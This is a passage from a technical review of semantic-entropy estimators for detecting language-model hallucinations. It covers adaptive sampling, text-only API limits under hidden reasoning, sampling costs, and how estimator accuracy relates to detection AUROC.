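With 16 answers per question, steering raised the average AUROC from 0.736 to 0.816 over 15 combinations of model and dataset. On the 11 combinations where SDLG also applies, steering averaged 0.806 and SDLG 0.775. Many of the individual differences are within the noise, because each result comes from only five subsamples of 200 questions, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.06 for steering. Park and Cho had to adapt SDLG to models that split text into tokens differently from the entailment model, and they suspect this weakened it.

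Steering is slow because the model must generate the answers one after another, and each candidate token must be compared with all the earlier answers. Applying the penalty only to the most probable candidates reduces the computation.

### Adaptive stopping with guided answers

*Efficient Hallucination Detection* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines variance-based stopping with a search for new meanings. Its Bayesian model has the same structure as Ciosek and colleagues' model, but sets the prior on K from the question itself and needs no earlier questions.

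The method begins with one ordinary answer. It removes each token in turn and measures how much the meaning changes, which gives the token's importance. It then computes a weighted perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the tokens, with important tokens counting more. The weighted perplexity is used as the mean of a Poisson prior on K, so the expected number of meanings under the prior is higher when the model assigned low probabilities to important tokens.

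As long as the variance exceeds the threshold, the method picks an existing answer at random and replaces one of its most important tokens with one of the three most probable alternatives. The language model then completes the answer. As in SDLG, the new answer's weight is the probability of the replacement token. The method adds this weight to the count for the answer's meaning and updates the posterior, including the probabilities for K.

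Two details of the update are doubtful. First, an ordinary answer counts as 1 whatever its probability, while a forced one counts as its token probability. If the first Olympics answer were "London" and the method replaced it with "Chicago", the counts would be 1 and about 0.05, although the model gives the strings probabilities of 0.08 and 0.05. Second, the method scales up the Dirichlet parameters as if every answer had full weight. One ordinary answer and nine forced ones with weights of 0.1 have an effective sample size of 3.3, but the method counts them as ten. This makes the posterior variance too small and can stop the sampling too early.

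Another problem with the printed formula for updating K is that it uses the same data twice. It averages the likelihood over a distribution that already includes the counts.

### Results and the 12.6% gain

Sun and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B on CoQA, TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They adjusted the variance threshold so that their method used the same average number of answers as the others. The table shows AUROC averaged over the twelve combinations of model and dataset.

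| Method | 2 answers | 5 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, random draws | 0.700 | 0.800 |
| Semantic entropy, SDLG | 0.710 | 0.810 |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.800 | 0.861 |

In their abstract, Sun and colleagues report an average AUROC improvement of 12.6% with the same number of answers. This figure is the relative gain over SDLG at two answers, from 0.710 to 0.800, or 8.9 points. At five answers, the relative gain is 6.3%, or 5.1 points. They also report a largest gain of 16.9%, which is actually 16.9 points, from 0.703 to 0.872 for Mistral on TriviaQA.

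The averages fit the abstract's other claim, that the method achieves comparable performance with about 50% fewer samples. With two answers, it matches random draws with five and comes within about a point of SDLG with five.

The comparison omits the closest earlier method, the estimator of Ciosek and colleagues. Tests on TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B give some idea of what each part contributes. At an average of two answers, the full method scored 0.855. Without the guided search it scored 0.823, and with a fixed number of answers it scored 0.798. Without the Bayesian estimator as well, it scored 0.759. On this dataset, adaptive stopping helped more than the search for new meanings, and a large part of the gain came from the estimator.

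Sun and colleagues' labels may favour methods that measure how much answers vary. They drew three answers per question and labelled the question a hallucination if any answer contradicted the reference. A model whose answers vary is more likely to fail this test even if its usual answer is right. By this standard, Llama-2-7B hallucinated on 98.5% of SimpleQA questions, so the AUROC there depends heavily on the other 1.5%.

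### Which methods need token probabilities

Only the stopping rule can work without token probabilities. The methods that search for new meanings also need some control over how the model generates answers.

| Method | Probabilities needed | Control needed |
|---|---|---|
| Variance-based stopping from counts | None | None |
| Ciosek and colleagues | Those of the sampled strings | None |
| SDLG | Also those of alternative tokens | Continuing from a chosen beginning |
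| Sun and colleagues | Also those of alternative tokens | Continuing from a chosen beginning |
| Park and Cho | Those of all candidates the penalty covers | Changing the probabilities before each draw |

With counts alone, the first answer changes neither the estimate nor its variance, because the Dirichlet prior treats all meanings alike.

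## Estimating through an API that returns only text

Most people use the strongest models through a company's API (application programming interface), and the company decides what to return besides the text. As of late 2026, OpenAI and Google return no token probabilities for many of their newest models, which rules out likelihood weighting and every method that uses the leftover probability. Even when probabilities are available, they can be the wrong ones, because many current models reason at length before they answer.

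### What the providers return

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature and log-probability settings from a request unless the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before answering, is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't run without reasoning, so they never return log-probabilities and always use OpenAI's own temperature. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept both settings when reasoning is off. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) announces the newer GPT-6.2 models without stating whether they accept either setting, but one test request would show this.

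The restriction is older than GPT-6. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a contributor quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" from the GPT-5 series. GPT-5.1 did return some log-probabilities, but one way of requesting them produced a normal reply with the values missing. Software should therefore check that the values are present even when the call succeeds.

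Google has also withdrawn log-probabilities from some newer models. It introduced them for Gemini models on its cloud platform, Vertex AI, in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a later post by J_Kvt on Google's forum, asked why they worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with newer models. A reply said that Gemini 3 models intentionally no longer return them. Google now restricts the 2.5 models to people who have used them before (Google, 2026). Google's changelog doesn't make clear whether Gemini 4 returns log-probabilities, so this also needs to be checked with a test request.

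Google also deprecated the temperature setting in July 2026, along with the two settings that cut off unlikely tokens. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, that model ignores any custom value without returning an error.

Anthropic's API has historically returned text without log-probabilities for its Claude models, so counting is the safe assumption there.

| Model | Token log-probabilities | Temperature |
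|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Fixed |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Adjustable only with reasoning off |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | Fixed |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, for existing users | Adjustable |
| Open-weight model on the user's own server | Yes | Adjustable |

An API that returns log-probabilities may also return those of alternative tokens. For Gemini, the LangChain software library lets the user request between 1 and 20 candidates per step. Computing a sequence's probability requires only the log-probabilities of the tokens the model chose, and these tokens may not be among the top candidates. Google's separate responseLogprobs setting returns the chosen tokens' log-probabilities, according to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*. The user should also check whether the returned list includes the end token.

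Anyone who downloads an open-weight model avoids these limits. The Hugging Face forum thread *Add scores output from TGI* describes how one widely used server program returns the log-probability of every output token on request.

Semantic entropy can still be estimated when the temperature is fixed. The ten answers are draws from the distribution over meanings that the provider's settings produce, which is also the distribution that users of the product face. A fixed temperature does affect which answer can be checked. McCabe and colleagues generated that answer separately at temperature 0.1. A user who can't set the temperature can instead check an eleventh draw or an answer from the largest cluster.

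### Log-probabilities after hidden reasoning

A reasoning model first writes a chain of reasoning, which the provider usually hides, and then an answer that depends on it. Let z be the chain. The probability of an answer string is an average over all the chains the model might have written:

p(s|x) = Σ p(z|x) p(s|x, z), summed over all chains z

Semantic entropy requires p(s|x), but the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens give p(s|x, z), the probability of the answer after one particular chain of reasoning z. That chain has often already determined the answer, so this probability can be close to one even when another chain would have led to a different answer.

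Suppose a model is asked which city hosted the 1904 Olympics, and it has only two possible chains. One recalls the Games correctly, and the other confuses them with the 1908 Games, which London hosted. Each city can be worded in only one way.

| Chain | Probability of the chain | "St. Louis" after it | "London" after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls 1904 correctly | 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Confuses 1904 with 1908 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
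| Average over both chains | | 0.696 | 0.304 |

The true semantic entropy is 0.61 nats, but the entropy after either chain is only 0.06. In 99% of calls, the answer has a reported probability of 0.99, regardless of the city. With two possible meanings, the constrained Bayesian estimator would estimate the entropy as 0.03 after one such answer.

More answers expose the conflict but don't resolve it. Suppose ten calls return "St. Louis" seven times and "London" three times, always with a reported probability of 0.99. The probabilities of the two distinct strings then sum to 1.98, which leaves −0.98 for unseen strings. No distribution can satisfy the minimums of the constrained posterior, because both cities would need a probability of at least 0.99. Rescaled likelihood weighting, with each string counted once, gives each city a share of one half and an entropy of 0.69, and it would give the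 same result if the split were nine to one.

Counting avoids the problem because each new request draws a new chain and then an answer. The answers are therefore draws from p(s|x), and the share of each meaning is correct on average. Here the shares are 0.7 and 0.3, which give an entropy of 0.61. The usual downward bias remains, so over many samples of ten answers the estimate would average about 0.56.

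With an open-weight model, a user can improve the estimate slightly by computing the probability of each distinct answer after each of the ten chains, then averaging these probabilities across chains. This is a true application of the Rao-Blackwell theorem, since it replaces each count with its expected value given the chain. The gain is tiny when the reasoning determines the answer. In the example, averaging reduces the standard deviation of the share for St. Louis from 0.145 to 0.142. The method helps more when the chain leaves the answer open, but it still misses wordings that never appeared in the sample.

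Turning reasoning off restores usable log-probabilities on GPT-6 Luna and similar models, but the estimate then measures the model's semantic entropy when it answers without reasoning. This may be higher or lower than its semantic entropy with reasoning, so the estimate is appropriate only if the deployed system also runs without reasoning.

### The estimators by access

The next table sorts the estimators by what the API has to return.

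| Estimator | API must return | User must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete; Miller-Madow with observed meanings; jackknife; Grassberger | Text | Nothing further |
| Chao-Shen | Text | A convention for samples in which all answers differ |
| Hybrid | Text | Entailment probabilities for every pair of answers |
| SENECA | Text | Nothing further, with its default estimate of unseen meanings |
| Dirichlet posterior without constraints; NSB | Text | The number of possible meanings, or a prior on it; for the Dirichlet, also a prior weight |
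| Likelihood-weighted | Text and sequence probabilities | Nothing further |
| Unobserved Probability; Evidential Semantic Entropy | Text and sequence probabilities | For the evidential method, a record of which meanings are versions of others |
| Constrained Bayesian posterior | Text and sequence probabilities | A prior weight and a prior on the number of meanings |

The hybrid estimator works with black-box access because its entailment probabilities come from the user's own grouping model, not from the model under test. The methods in the last three rows need the sequence probabilities p(s|x), so they can't be used with a reasoning model, even when its API returns log-probabilities.

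### A procedure for ten calls

1. Choose the most specific model name on offer and fix the prompt, the reasoning effort and the output limit. Ask for a short answer, which is easier to group. Turn off web search and other tools unless the deployed system uses them. Where the temperature is adjustable, use the deployed system's value, or 1 to match the usual definition. Leave the random seed unset.
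2. Send the question in ten separate requests, each starting a new conversation with no earlier answer in it.
3. Keep every complete answer. A refusal is also a reply to the question and forms a meaning of its own. Repeat only the calls that fail for technical reasons. If some answers reach the output limit, raise it and start again, because dropping them would favour short chains of reasoning.
4. Group the answers by meaning.
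5. Record the number of answers, the count for each meaning, and the numbers of meanings that appeared exactly once and exactly twice. Also save the text, the time and the model name that the API reports for each call.
6. Compute the discrete estimate and one corrected estimate.

The discrete estimate allows comparison with published work that uses the same number of answers. For the corrected estimate, SENECA is a reasonable default. It needs only the counts, gives a value for every sample, and had the lowest errors in simulations with more than ten possible outcomes. Evidence from real model answers supports the hybrid more strongly, but nobody has compared its accuracy with SENECA's on such answers. The choice makes little difference on the Olympics sample, where Chao-Shen, the hybrid and SENECA all give about 1.8.

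Reporting both numbers matters more when one answer out of ten differs from the rest, because you can't tell from the counts which number is closer to the true value.

### When all ten answers agree or all differ

If all the answers agree, most of the text-only estimators give zero, and the Bayesian ones mainly reflect the prior. It is more informative to report how much probability the other meanings could have. If they have a total probability of u, the chance that N answers all give the main meaning is (1 − u)^N. Setting this to 5% gives

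u = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

The 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a different answer is 0.45 after five unanimous answers, 0.26 after ten and 0.14 after twenty. A user who can't tolerate a one-in-four chance of a different answer therefore needs more than ten calls, even if the first ten agree. Drawing ten more is sensible when an error would be serious.

If the grouping model puts all ten answers in different groups, the user should first read them, because the model may have separated answers that agree on the point in question but add different details. Asking for only a name or number often fixes this.

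If the ten answers really do differ in meaning, the sample gives a rough minimum for the number of possible meanings. Ten draws are most likely to all differ when the meanings are equally probable, and even then the chance is below 5% unless there are at least 19 meanings. The estimators disagree about how much probability belongs to unseen meanings. The Good-Turing estimate is 1, the formula that Pan and colleagues use gives 0.58, and SENECA can go up to 0.79. Their entropy estimates therefore depend mainly on each method's assumptions. The model's uncertainty is clearly high, so for most purposes a user can flag the question without choosing between the estimators.

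### What makes the answers dependent

All of the estimators assume that the answers are independent draws from one distribution. Several ordinary features of APIs can break this assumption.

Providers offer prompt caching, which reuses the computation for a repeated input. The model still generates each answer afresh, so the draws remain independent. But if the user's own software, or a service between the user and the provider, stores complete replies, ten calls may return the same answer and produce a false entropy estimate of zero. A fixed random seed can have the same effect. Google Cloud states that with a fixed seed, the model "makes a best effort to provide the same response" to repeated requests.

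Some APIs can return several completions of the same prompt. They can be used to estimate semantic entropy if the model generates each one separately, including its reasoning. If the completions share one chain of reasoning, they show only how the answer varies after that chain. In the two-chain example, all ten such answers would agree about 90% of the time.

Asking the model to list ten answers is worse, because the earlier items are in its context and it avoids repeating them. For the earlier model that assigns probability 0.9 to one meaning and 0.01 to each of ten others, the list might contain the common meaning once and nine rare ones, which gives an estimate of 2.30 when the true entropy is 0.56.

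Providers sometimes change the model behind a name, which can distort an entropy estimate if it happens between calls. If one version always answers "St. Louis" and the next always answers "London", pooling five answers from each gives an estimate of 0.69, although both versions have an entropy of zero. In October 2026, Google began automatically routing requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to a Google notice in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon, released in October, will leave the selection menu on December 15, and Google will automatically route requests for it after deprecating it. OpenAI updated the model behind "chat-latest" on October 7 and again on November 24.

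Dated versions, called snapshots, can prevent the model from changing between requests, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only the undated name. The best protection is to send all ten requests within a few minutes and compare the model names in the replies. A threshold tuned on one version needs retesting on the next.

### Calls, comparisons and prices

Sampling ten answers takes ten calls, or eleven if the answer being checked is generated separately. Without shortcuts, grouping n answers takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 10 for five answers, 45 for ten and 190 for twenty. A two-way entailment test runs the grouping model twice per pair, so ten answers need up to 90 runs.

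Two shortcuts reduce the number of comparisons. Identical strings need no comparison, and a new answer needs comparing with only one member of each existing cluster. When the ten Olympics answers arrive with the common cities first, comparing with one member per cluster cuts the 45 comparisons to 16, and also skipping repeated strings cuts them to 13. If all ten answers differ in meaning, neither shortcut helps. The hybrid estimator can't use the cluster shortcut because its graph-based count requires the entailment probabilities for every pair.

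With a reasoning model, generation costs far more than grouping. OpenAI's standard prices for GPT-6.1 Sol are $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, including hidden reasoning tokens. If each call uses 100 input tokens and 500 output tokens, ten calls cost about 5 cents, or $52 for a thousand questions. On GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 and $0.50 per million, the same thousand questions cost $2.60. Luna could also do the grouping. With 150 input tokens and 5 output tokens per run, 90 runs cost about 0.16 cents per question.

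Prompt caching makes repeated sampling much cheaper when the question comes with a long document. On GPT-6.1 Sol, sending a 10,000-token document ten times costs 20 cents at the normal input price. Writing it to the cache once and reading it nine times costs 3.4 cents. It helps to wait for the first reply before sending the other nine requests, because simultaneous requests may all arrive before the cache is ready.

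### Tests on closed models

Text-only estimators are needed mainly for closed models, but most tests of them use open-weight ones. McCabe and colleagues and Pan and colleagues both cite commercial APIs that withhold probabilities as a reason for their work, but their experiments use models such as Llama, Mistral and Phi. Farquhar and colleagues, however, applied discrete semantic entropy to GPT-4's biographies, with only four items per question.

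*SeSE* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) adapted discrete semantic entropy to long answers as a baseline for its own method, which arranges sampled answers in a hierarchy of meanings. The long-answer experiments used Google's closed Gemini-3-Flash and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1, on two datasets about people and other entities described in Wikipedia. Because a long answer contains many claims, the methods score each claim separately rather than the whole answer.

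Zhao and colleagues report that their method outperformed strong baselines across 24 combinations of model and dataset. Only two of those combinations use the closed model; the other 22, including all 20 with short answers, use open-weight models. The experiments measure how well each method detects false claims, not how close its estimate is to the true entropy.

The errors in nats reported for the hybrid and other estimators therefore come from small open-weight models that answer directly, and they may not hold for a large model with hidden reasoning. A user can check this on a sample of their own questions by drawing 100 answers to each as a reference and ten more for the estimate, so that the two sets don't share sampling error. For 100 questions on GPT-6.1 Sol, this takes 11,000 calls and costs about $57 at the token counts assumed above. The reference has to come from counts, so it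 will be slightly too low, by about 0.05 nats if there are ten equally likely meanings.

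## Does a better estimate catch more wrong answers?

One estimator can be far more accurate in nats than another and still detect wrong answers no better, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the questions. A correction catches more errors only if it changes that ranking to match the risk of error more closely.

### Few patterns, many ties

Five answers can form only seven patterns of cluster sizes, ten can form 42, and twenty can form 627. An estimator that uses only the counts gives the same score to every question with the same pattern, so with five answers each, a thousand questions share at most seven scores. With ten answers, the discrete estimator has only 39 different values, because a few patterns give the same value. For example, clusters of 6, 2, 1 and 1 give 1.09, as do clusters of 4, 3 and 3.

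The next table shows what the Chao-Shen correction does to the seven patterns.

| Cluster sizes | Discrete | Chao-Shen |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 3, 2 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.95 | 1.49 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.05 | 1.36 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.33 | 2.28 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.61 | 3.49 (by convention) |

Chao-Shen more than doubles the score for five singletons but barely changes the order of the patterns. It reverses only two of the 21 pairs, scoring a 4-1 split above 3-2 and a 3-1-1 split above 2-2-1. So the AUROC can change only through questions with those four patterns.

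The largest tie is usually at zero, where all the sampled answers agree. Suppose this happens for 60% of the questions a model gets right and 20% of those it gets wrong. Then 12% of all comparisons between a wrong answer and a right one are ties at zero. Another 56% are between a unanimous sample and a divided one, so their outcome is fixed too. A count-based correction can affect only the remaining 32%. If it raised the AUROC among the divided samples from 0.60 to 0.65, the overall AUROC would rise from 0.732 to 0.748.

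### Exact entropy can give the wrong order

Even the true entropy does not measure the risk of a wrong answer. If each question has one right answer and the model is calibrated, a meaning with probability 0.85 is right 85% of the time. The chance that the model's most probable answer is wrong is then one minus that answer's probability. Entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other meanings.

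A more accurate entropy estimate can be worse at ranking questions by their risk of error. If a model gives two meanings a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69 and the risk is 50%. If, on another question, it gives one meaning 0.85 and fifteen others 0.01 each, the entropy is higher, at 0.83, but the risk is only 15%. The exact entropy therefore ranks the safer question as more uncertain. The discrete estimate from ten answers ranks them correctly, averaging 0.64 for the first question and 0.47 for the second, because it misses most of the rare meanings, which have little effect on the risk. A correction that restored those meanings would bring the estimate closer to the exact entropy but make the ranking worse.

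Real models are not perfectly calibrated, and entropy and risk usually rise together. Only experiments can show how often the difference matters.

### Detection tests

McCabe and colleagues tested eleven uncertainty scores on five models and three datasets, using ten answers per question. GPT-4o-mini judged whether a separate low-temperature answer was correct by comparing it with the reference answer. For each combination of model and dataset, McCabe and colleagues compared each pair of scores by AUROC, allowing for the uncertainty in each AUROC value. They then converted the wins into an overall ranking with 95% confidence intervals.

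| Method | Rank interval |
|---|---|
| Graph-based count of meanings | 1–3 |
| Kernel Language Entropy | 1–3 |
| Hybrid count of possible meanings | 1–4 |
| Predictive entropy | 3–4 |
| Hybrid entropy | 4–5 |
| Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy | 6 |
| Discrete, Chao-Shen and likelihood-weighted entropy; number of observed meanings; Good-Turing count | 7–11 |

The hybrid entropy estimator ranks above every other direct estimate of semantic entropy. Chao-Shen was also more accurate than counting on the same models, but it is in the bottom group with counting, so greater accuracy did not always raise an estimator's rank.

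Ties could explain the ranking. Each of the five methods in the bottom group gives one fixed score to every question whose answers agree. The six above them can distinguish between such questions because they use entailment between answers, similarity of wording or the variety of strings. The hybrid estimator's formula differs from Chao-Shen's only in its graph-based count, which also breaks its ties at zero. McCabe and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the higher-ranked methods may also do better because they use more information about samples whose answers disagree.

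The ranks don't show how large the differences in AUROC are. The intervals may also be too narrow, because the 100 simulated comparisons for each pair of methods on each combination of model and dataset add no new questions or models.

McCabe and Huang ran a larger test with five models of 3.8 to 32 billion parameters and six datasets, using up to 1,000 questions from each. They again drew ten answers per question and combined the AUROCs with a random-effects meta-analysis, which allows the true value to vary between settings. SENECA, Chao-Shen, James-Stein and two other corrected estimators all had a higher combined AUROC than the discrete and likelihood-weighted estimators. The combined AUROCs of these five differed by at most about 0.00055.

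In simulations with more than ten possible outcomes, James-Stein's average error was 1.2 to 2.8 times SENECA's, depending on the type of distribution. On real questions, the two methods detected wrong answers almost equally well. This is the clearest evidence that a more accurate entropy estimate does not necessarily catch more wrong answers. McCabe and Huang point out that detection is a ranking task and does not strictly test entropy estimation.

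The graph-based count, the hybrid entropy and SENECA-U had the three highest combined AUROCs. SENECA-U is a version of SENECA that takes its number of possible meanings from the graph-based count. This agrees with the earlier ranking, in which the graph-based count had the highest estimated strength. A second judging prompt, which asked only whether the answer was right, gave similar results. One weakness is that the judge, Granite-4.0-H-Small, was also one of the five models tested.

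Pan and colleagues varied the number of answers. The next table gives the AUROC averaged over four datasets and two kinds of correctness label.

| Answers | Discrete, listed as "plugin" | SHADE | Discrete, listed as "DSE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.671 | 0.694 | 0.639 |
| 8 | 0.703 | 0.709 | 0.616 |
| 10 | 0.705 | 0.694 | 0.649 |

SHADE leads plain counting by 0.023 with five answers but trails it by 0.011 with ten. A shrinking advantage is plausible, since a correction has more to correct in a smaller sample, and the Bayesian estimator's advantage over counting also shrank with more answers. But the evidence is weak. The paper defines discrete semantic entropy (DSE) as the plug-in estimate from cluster frequencies, so its rows for the two should be identical. They differ by 0.032 to 0.087, more than SHADE and counting ever do. SHADE's own score also falls from 0.709 to 0.694 with two more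 answers, which suggests that differences of 0.01 or 0.02 are within the noise. About two thirds of SHADE's deficit at ten answers comes from one column, HotpotQA with one kind of label, where counting scores 0.784 and SHADE 0.725.

### Errors in labels and clusters

Pan and colleagues suggest that label noise helps explain why a better count of meanings did not always detect errors better. If the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the uncertainty score, we can calculate their effect. Let a be the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong, and b the share labelled right that really are right. Then

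measured AUROC − 0.5 = (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

With a and b both at 0.9, true values of 0.80 and 0.78 become 0.740 and 0.724. The better method's value drops more but is still higher.

Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, observed this pattern. They labelled a model's answers to 50 ambiguous reading-comprehension questions by hand, then replaced their labels with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The scores with the highest AUROC dropped the most. Random label noise can therefore hide a gain, but it can't make the worse method score higher on average. A reversal like the one at ten answers must come from chance or from labelling mistakes that are related to the scores.

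McCabe and colleagues note that when clustering wrongly separates paraphrases, it raises the entropy estimate and can offset the downward bias of counting. They compared their clustering method with a person's grouping of GPT-4o-mini's answers. On questions where the person found only one meaning, the method agreed on 89% of pairs and wrongly separated the other 11%. One stray cluster with about 6% of the answers would produce that error rate and raise the entropy from zero to 0.22 nats.

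These clustering mistakes raise the entropy estimate for some questions and not others, so they can change the ranking, which an equal increase for every question would not. With either the discrete or the Chao-Shen estimator, one misplaced paraphrase is enough to rank a question that may be safe as more uncertain than every question with unanimous answers. In this case, a better clustering model would help more than a better estimator.

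### Several right answers

Some questions have many right answers. The earlier request to name a piece by Beethoven has hundreds, and a model that knows them well may name a different one each time. The semantic entropy is then high even though the answers are correct. A better estimator will measure that entropy more accurately, and so rank the question as more likely to get a wrong answer.

For such questions, Ilia and Aziz propose instead measuring the probability that the model gives an adequate answer. Their method, PROBAR, draws ten answers, uses a second model to judge whether each is acceptable, and takes the acceptable share as a confidence score. If a model answers "What is a date?" sometimes with the fruit and sometimes with the calendar day, its semantic entropy is high but its PROBAR score can be perfect.

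The tests of PROBAR used four OPT models of 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, on two question-answering datasets and on predicting the next word of a text. PROBAR had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in nearly every setting. The exceptions include the 13-billion-parameter model on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, where most of the variation was in wording rather than meaning.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to semantic entropy. Ilia and Aziz divided each estimate by log k, where k is the number of observed meanings, to put questions on a common scale. Ten answers split evenly between two meanings then get the same maximum uncertainty as ten answers with ten different meanings. This discards the number of meanings, which is one of the more useful signals in the tests above. PROBAR also uses information from the second model, so it can reject an answer that the first model repeats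 every time. Ilia and Aziz think this explains its advantage on unambiguous questions.

### Errors without spread

No estimator of spread can detect an error that the model repeats in every sample. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B-A3B on TriviaQA and the Chinese dataset CSQA. They report that when all the sampled answers to a question had the same meaning, nearly half of such answers were wrong in some datasets. Their precision figures imply error rates for Qwen of 44% on CSQA and 25% on TriviaQA, and for ERNIE of 23% and 14%. Semantic entropy is zero for all these questions, so its AUROC among them is 0.5.

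Some of these errors come from false zeros, which sampling more answers or using sequence probabilities can reveal. In the other cases, the model is consistently wrong and the true entropy is close to zero.

Ma and colleagues instead use logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between logits and discards their overall level. They argue that this level reflects how familiar the model is with a subject. Their score averages the negative logits of the chosen tokens. Its AUROC was 0.589 to 0.667 on the unanimous questions, and on all questions it beat semantic entropy by 0.028 to 0.059.

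The experiment compared logits only with semantic entropy, so it doesn't show that they are better than ordinary token probabilities, which also differ between questions whose sampled answers all agree. Text-only APIs don't return logits or token probabilities.

### One answer instead of ten

*Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024; presented at ICLR 2026) argues that sampling may be unnecessary if the risk depends mainly on the most probable answer. The argument starts from scoring rules, which penalise a predicted distribution according to what actually happens. If the penalty is −log p(s|x), its average over the model's own answers is the entropy over strings. If the penalty is 0 when the outcome is the most probable string s* and 1 otherwise, the average is 1 − p(s*|x). Ranking questions by this quantity gives the same order as ranking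 them by −log p(s*|x).

Finding the most probable string exactly would require an enormous search, so a score called G-NLL approximates it by greedy decoding, which chooses the most probable token at each step. G-NLL is the negative log-probability of the greedy answer, without length normalisation. It requires one answer and no grouping. If the greedy answer to the Olympics question is "St. Louis", with probability 0.20, the score is 1.61.

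The experiments compared G-NLL with scores based on ten sampled answers. The models were Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Falcon Mamba (7 billion), each in base and instruction-tuned versions. The questions came from TriviaQA, SVAMP and Natural Questions, and the models answered in short phrases or full sentences.

| Score | Answers used | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| G-NLL | 1 | 0.721 |
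| Discrete semantic entropy | 10 | 0.707 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 10 | 0.703 |
| Semantic entropy, not normalised | 10 | 0.690 |
| Predictive entropy | 10 | 0.677 |

G-NLL was best in 13 of the 18 settings: 10 of the 12 with short answers and 3 of the 6 with full sentences. For the instruction-tuned models, which are closest to what people use, the discrete estimator averaged 0.613 on full sentences, against 0.597 for G-NLL. The gap was largest for the 70-billion-parameter model, at 0.600 against 0.562.

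The theory helps explain the difference, because it concerns the most probable string, while the risk depends on the most probable meaning. If a model's answers always have the same meaning but are split evenly among a hundred wordings, G-NLL is 4.61 and the semantic entropy is zero. Aichberger and colleagues mention a version of their score based on the most probable meaning, but estimating it takes several answers, and they leave it to future work.

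Other experiments are less favourable. In McCabe and Huang's test, where the models answered in full sentences, G-NLL ranked below the graph-based count, the hybrid entropy and SENECA-U. In Ciosek and colleagues' experiments, the log-probability of one low-temperature answer had an AUROC of at most 0.698, while counting five answers averaged 0.765. A single answer may therefore be enough when answers are short and token probabilities are available. It is not an option for most reasoning models, because the probability of the final answer depends on one hidden chain of reasoning.

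### When the value itself matters

A user who tunes a threshold on labelled questions doesn't need accurate entropies. If a correction raises all the scores without changing their order, the best threshold rises with them and the system flags the same questions. A tuned threshold is reliable only while the estimator and the number of answers sampled per question stay the same.

Underestimating entropy matters more when the threshold is chosen in advance. A system might reject any answer whose entropy exceeds log 2, or 0.69, the entropy of two equally likely meanings. For the earlier question with one meaning at 0.85 and fifteen at 0.01, the true entropy is 0.83, but the discrete estimate averages 0.47. The system would usually accept an answer that it would reject if it used the true entropy.

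Accuracy also affects the ranking when questions have different numbers of sampled answers, as they do with adaptive sampling. Suppose a system samples five answers to a question with ten equally likely meanings, and twenty answers to a question with five equally likely meanings. The true entropies are 2.30 and 1.61, but the discrete estimates average 1.35 and 1.50, so the more uncertain question gets the lower score. A system that stops early on some questions therefore needs an estimator with little bias, even if it only ranks them.

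The discrete estimator also understates differences in entropy between models or prompts. It misses more entropy when there are more possible meanings, so its estimate for a model whose answers vary a lot is too close to its estimate for one whose answers vary a little, even if both give ten answers.
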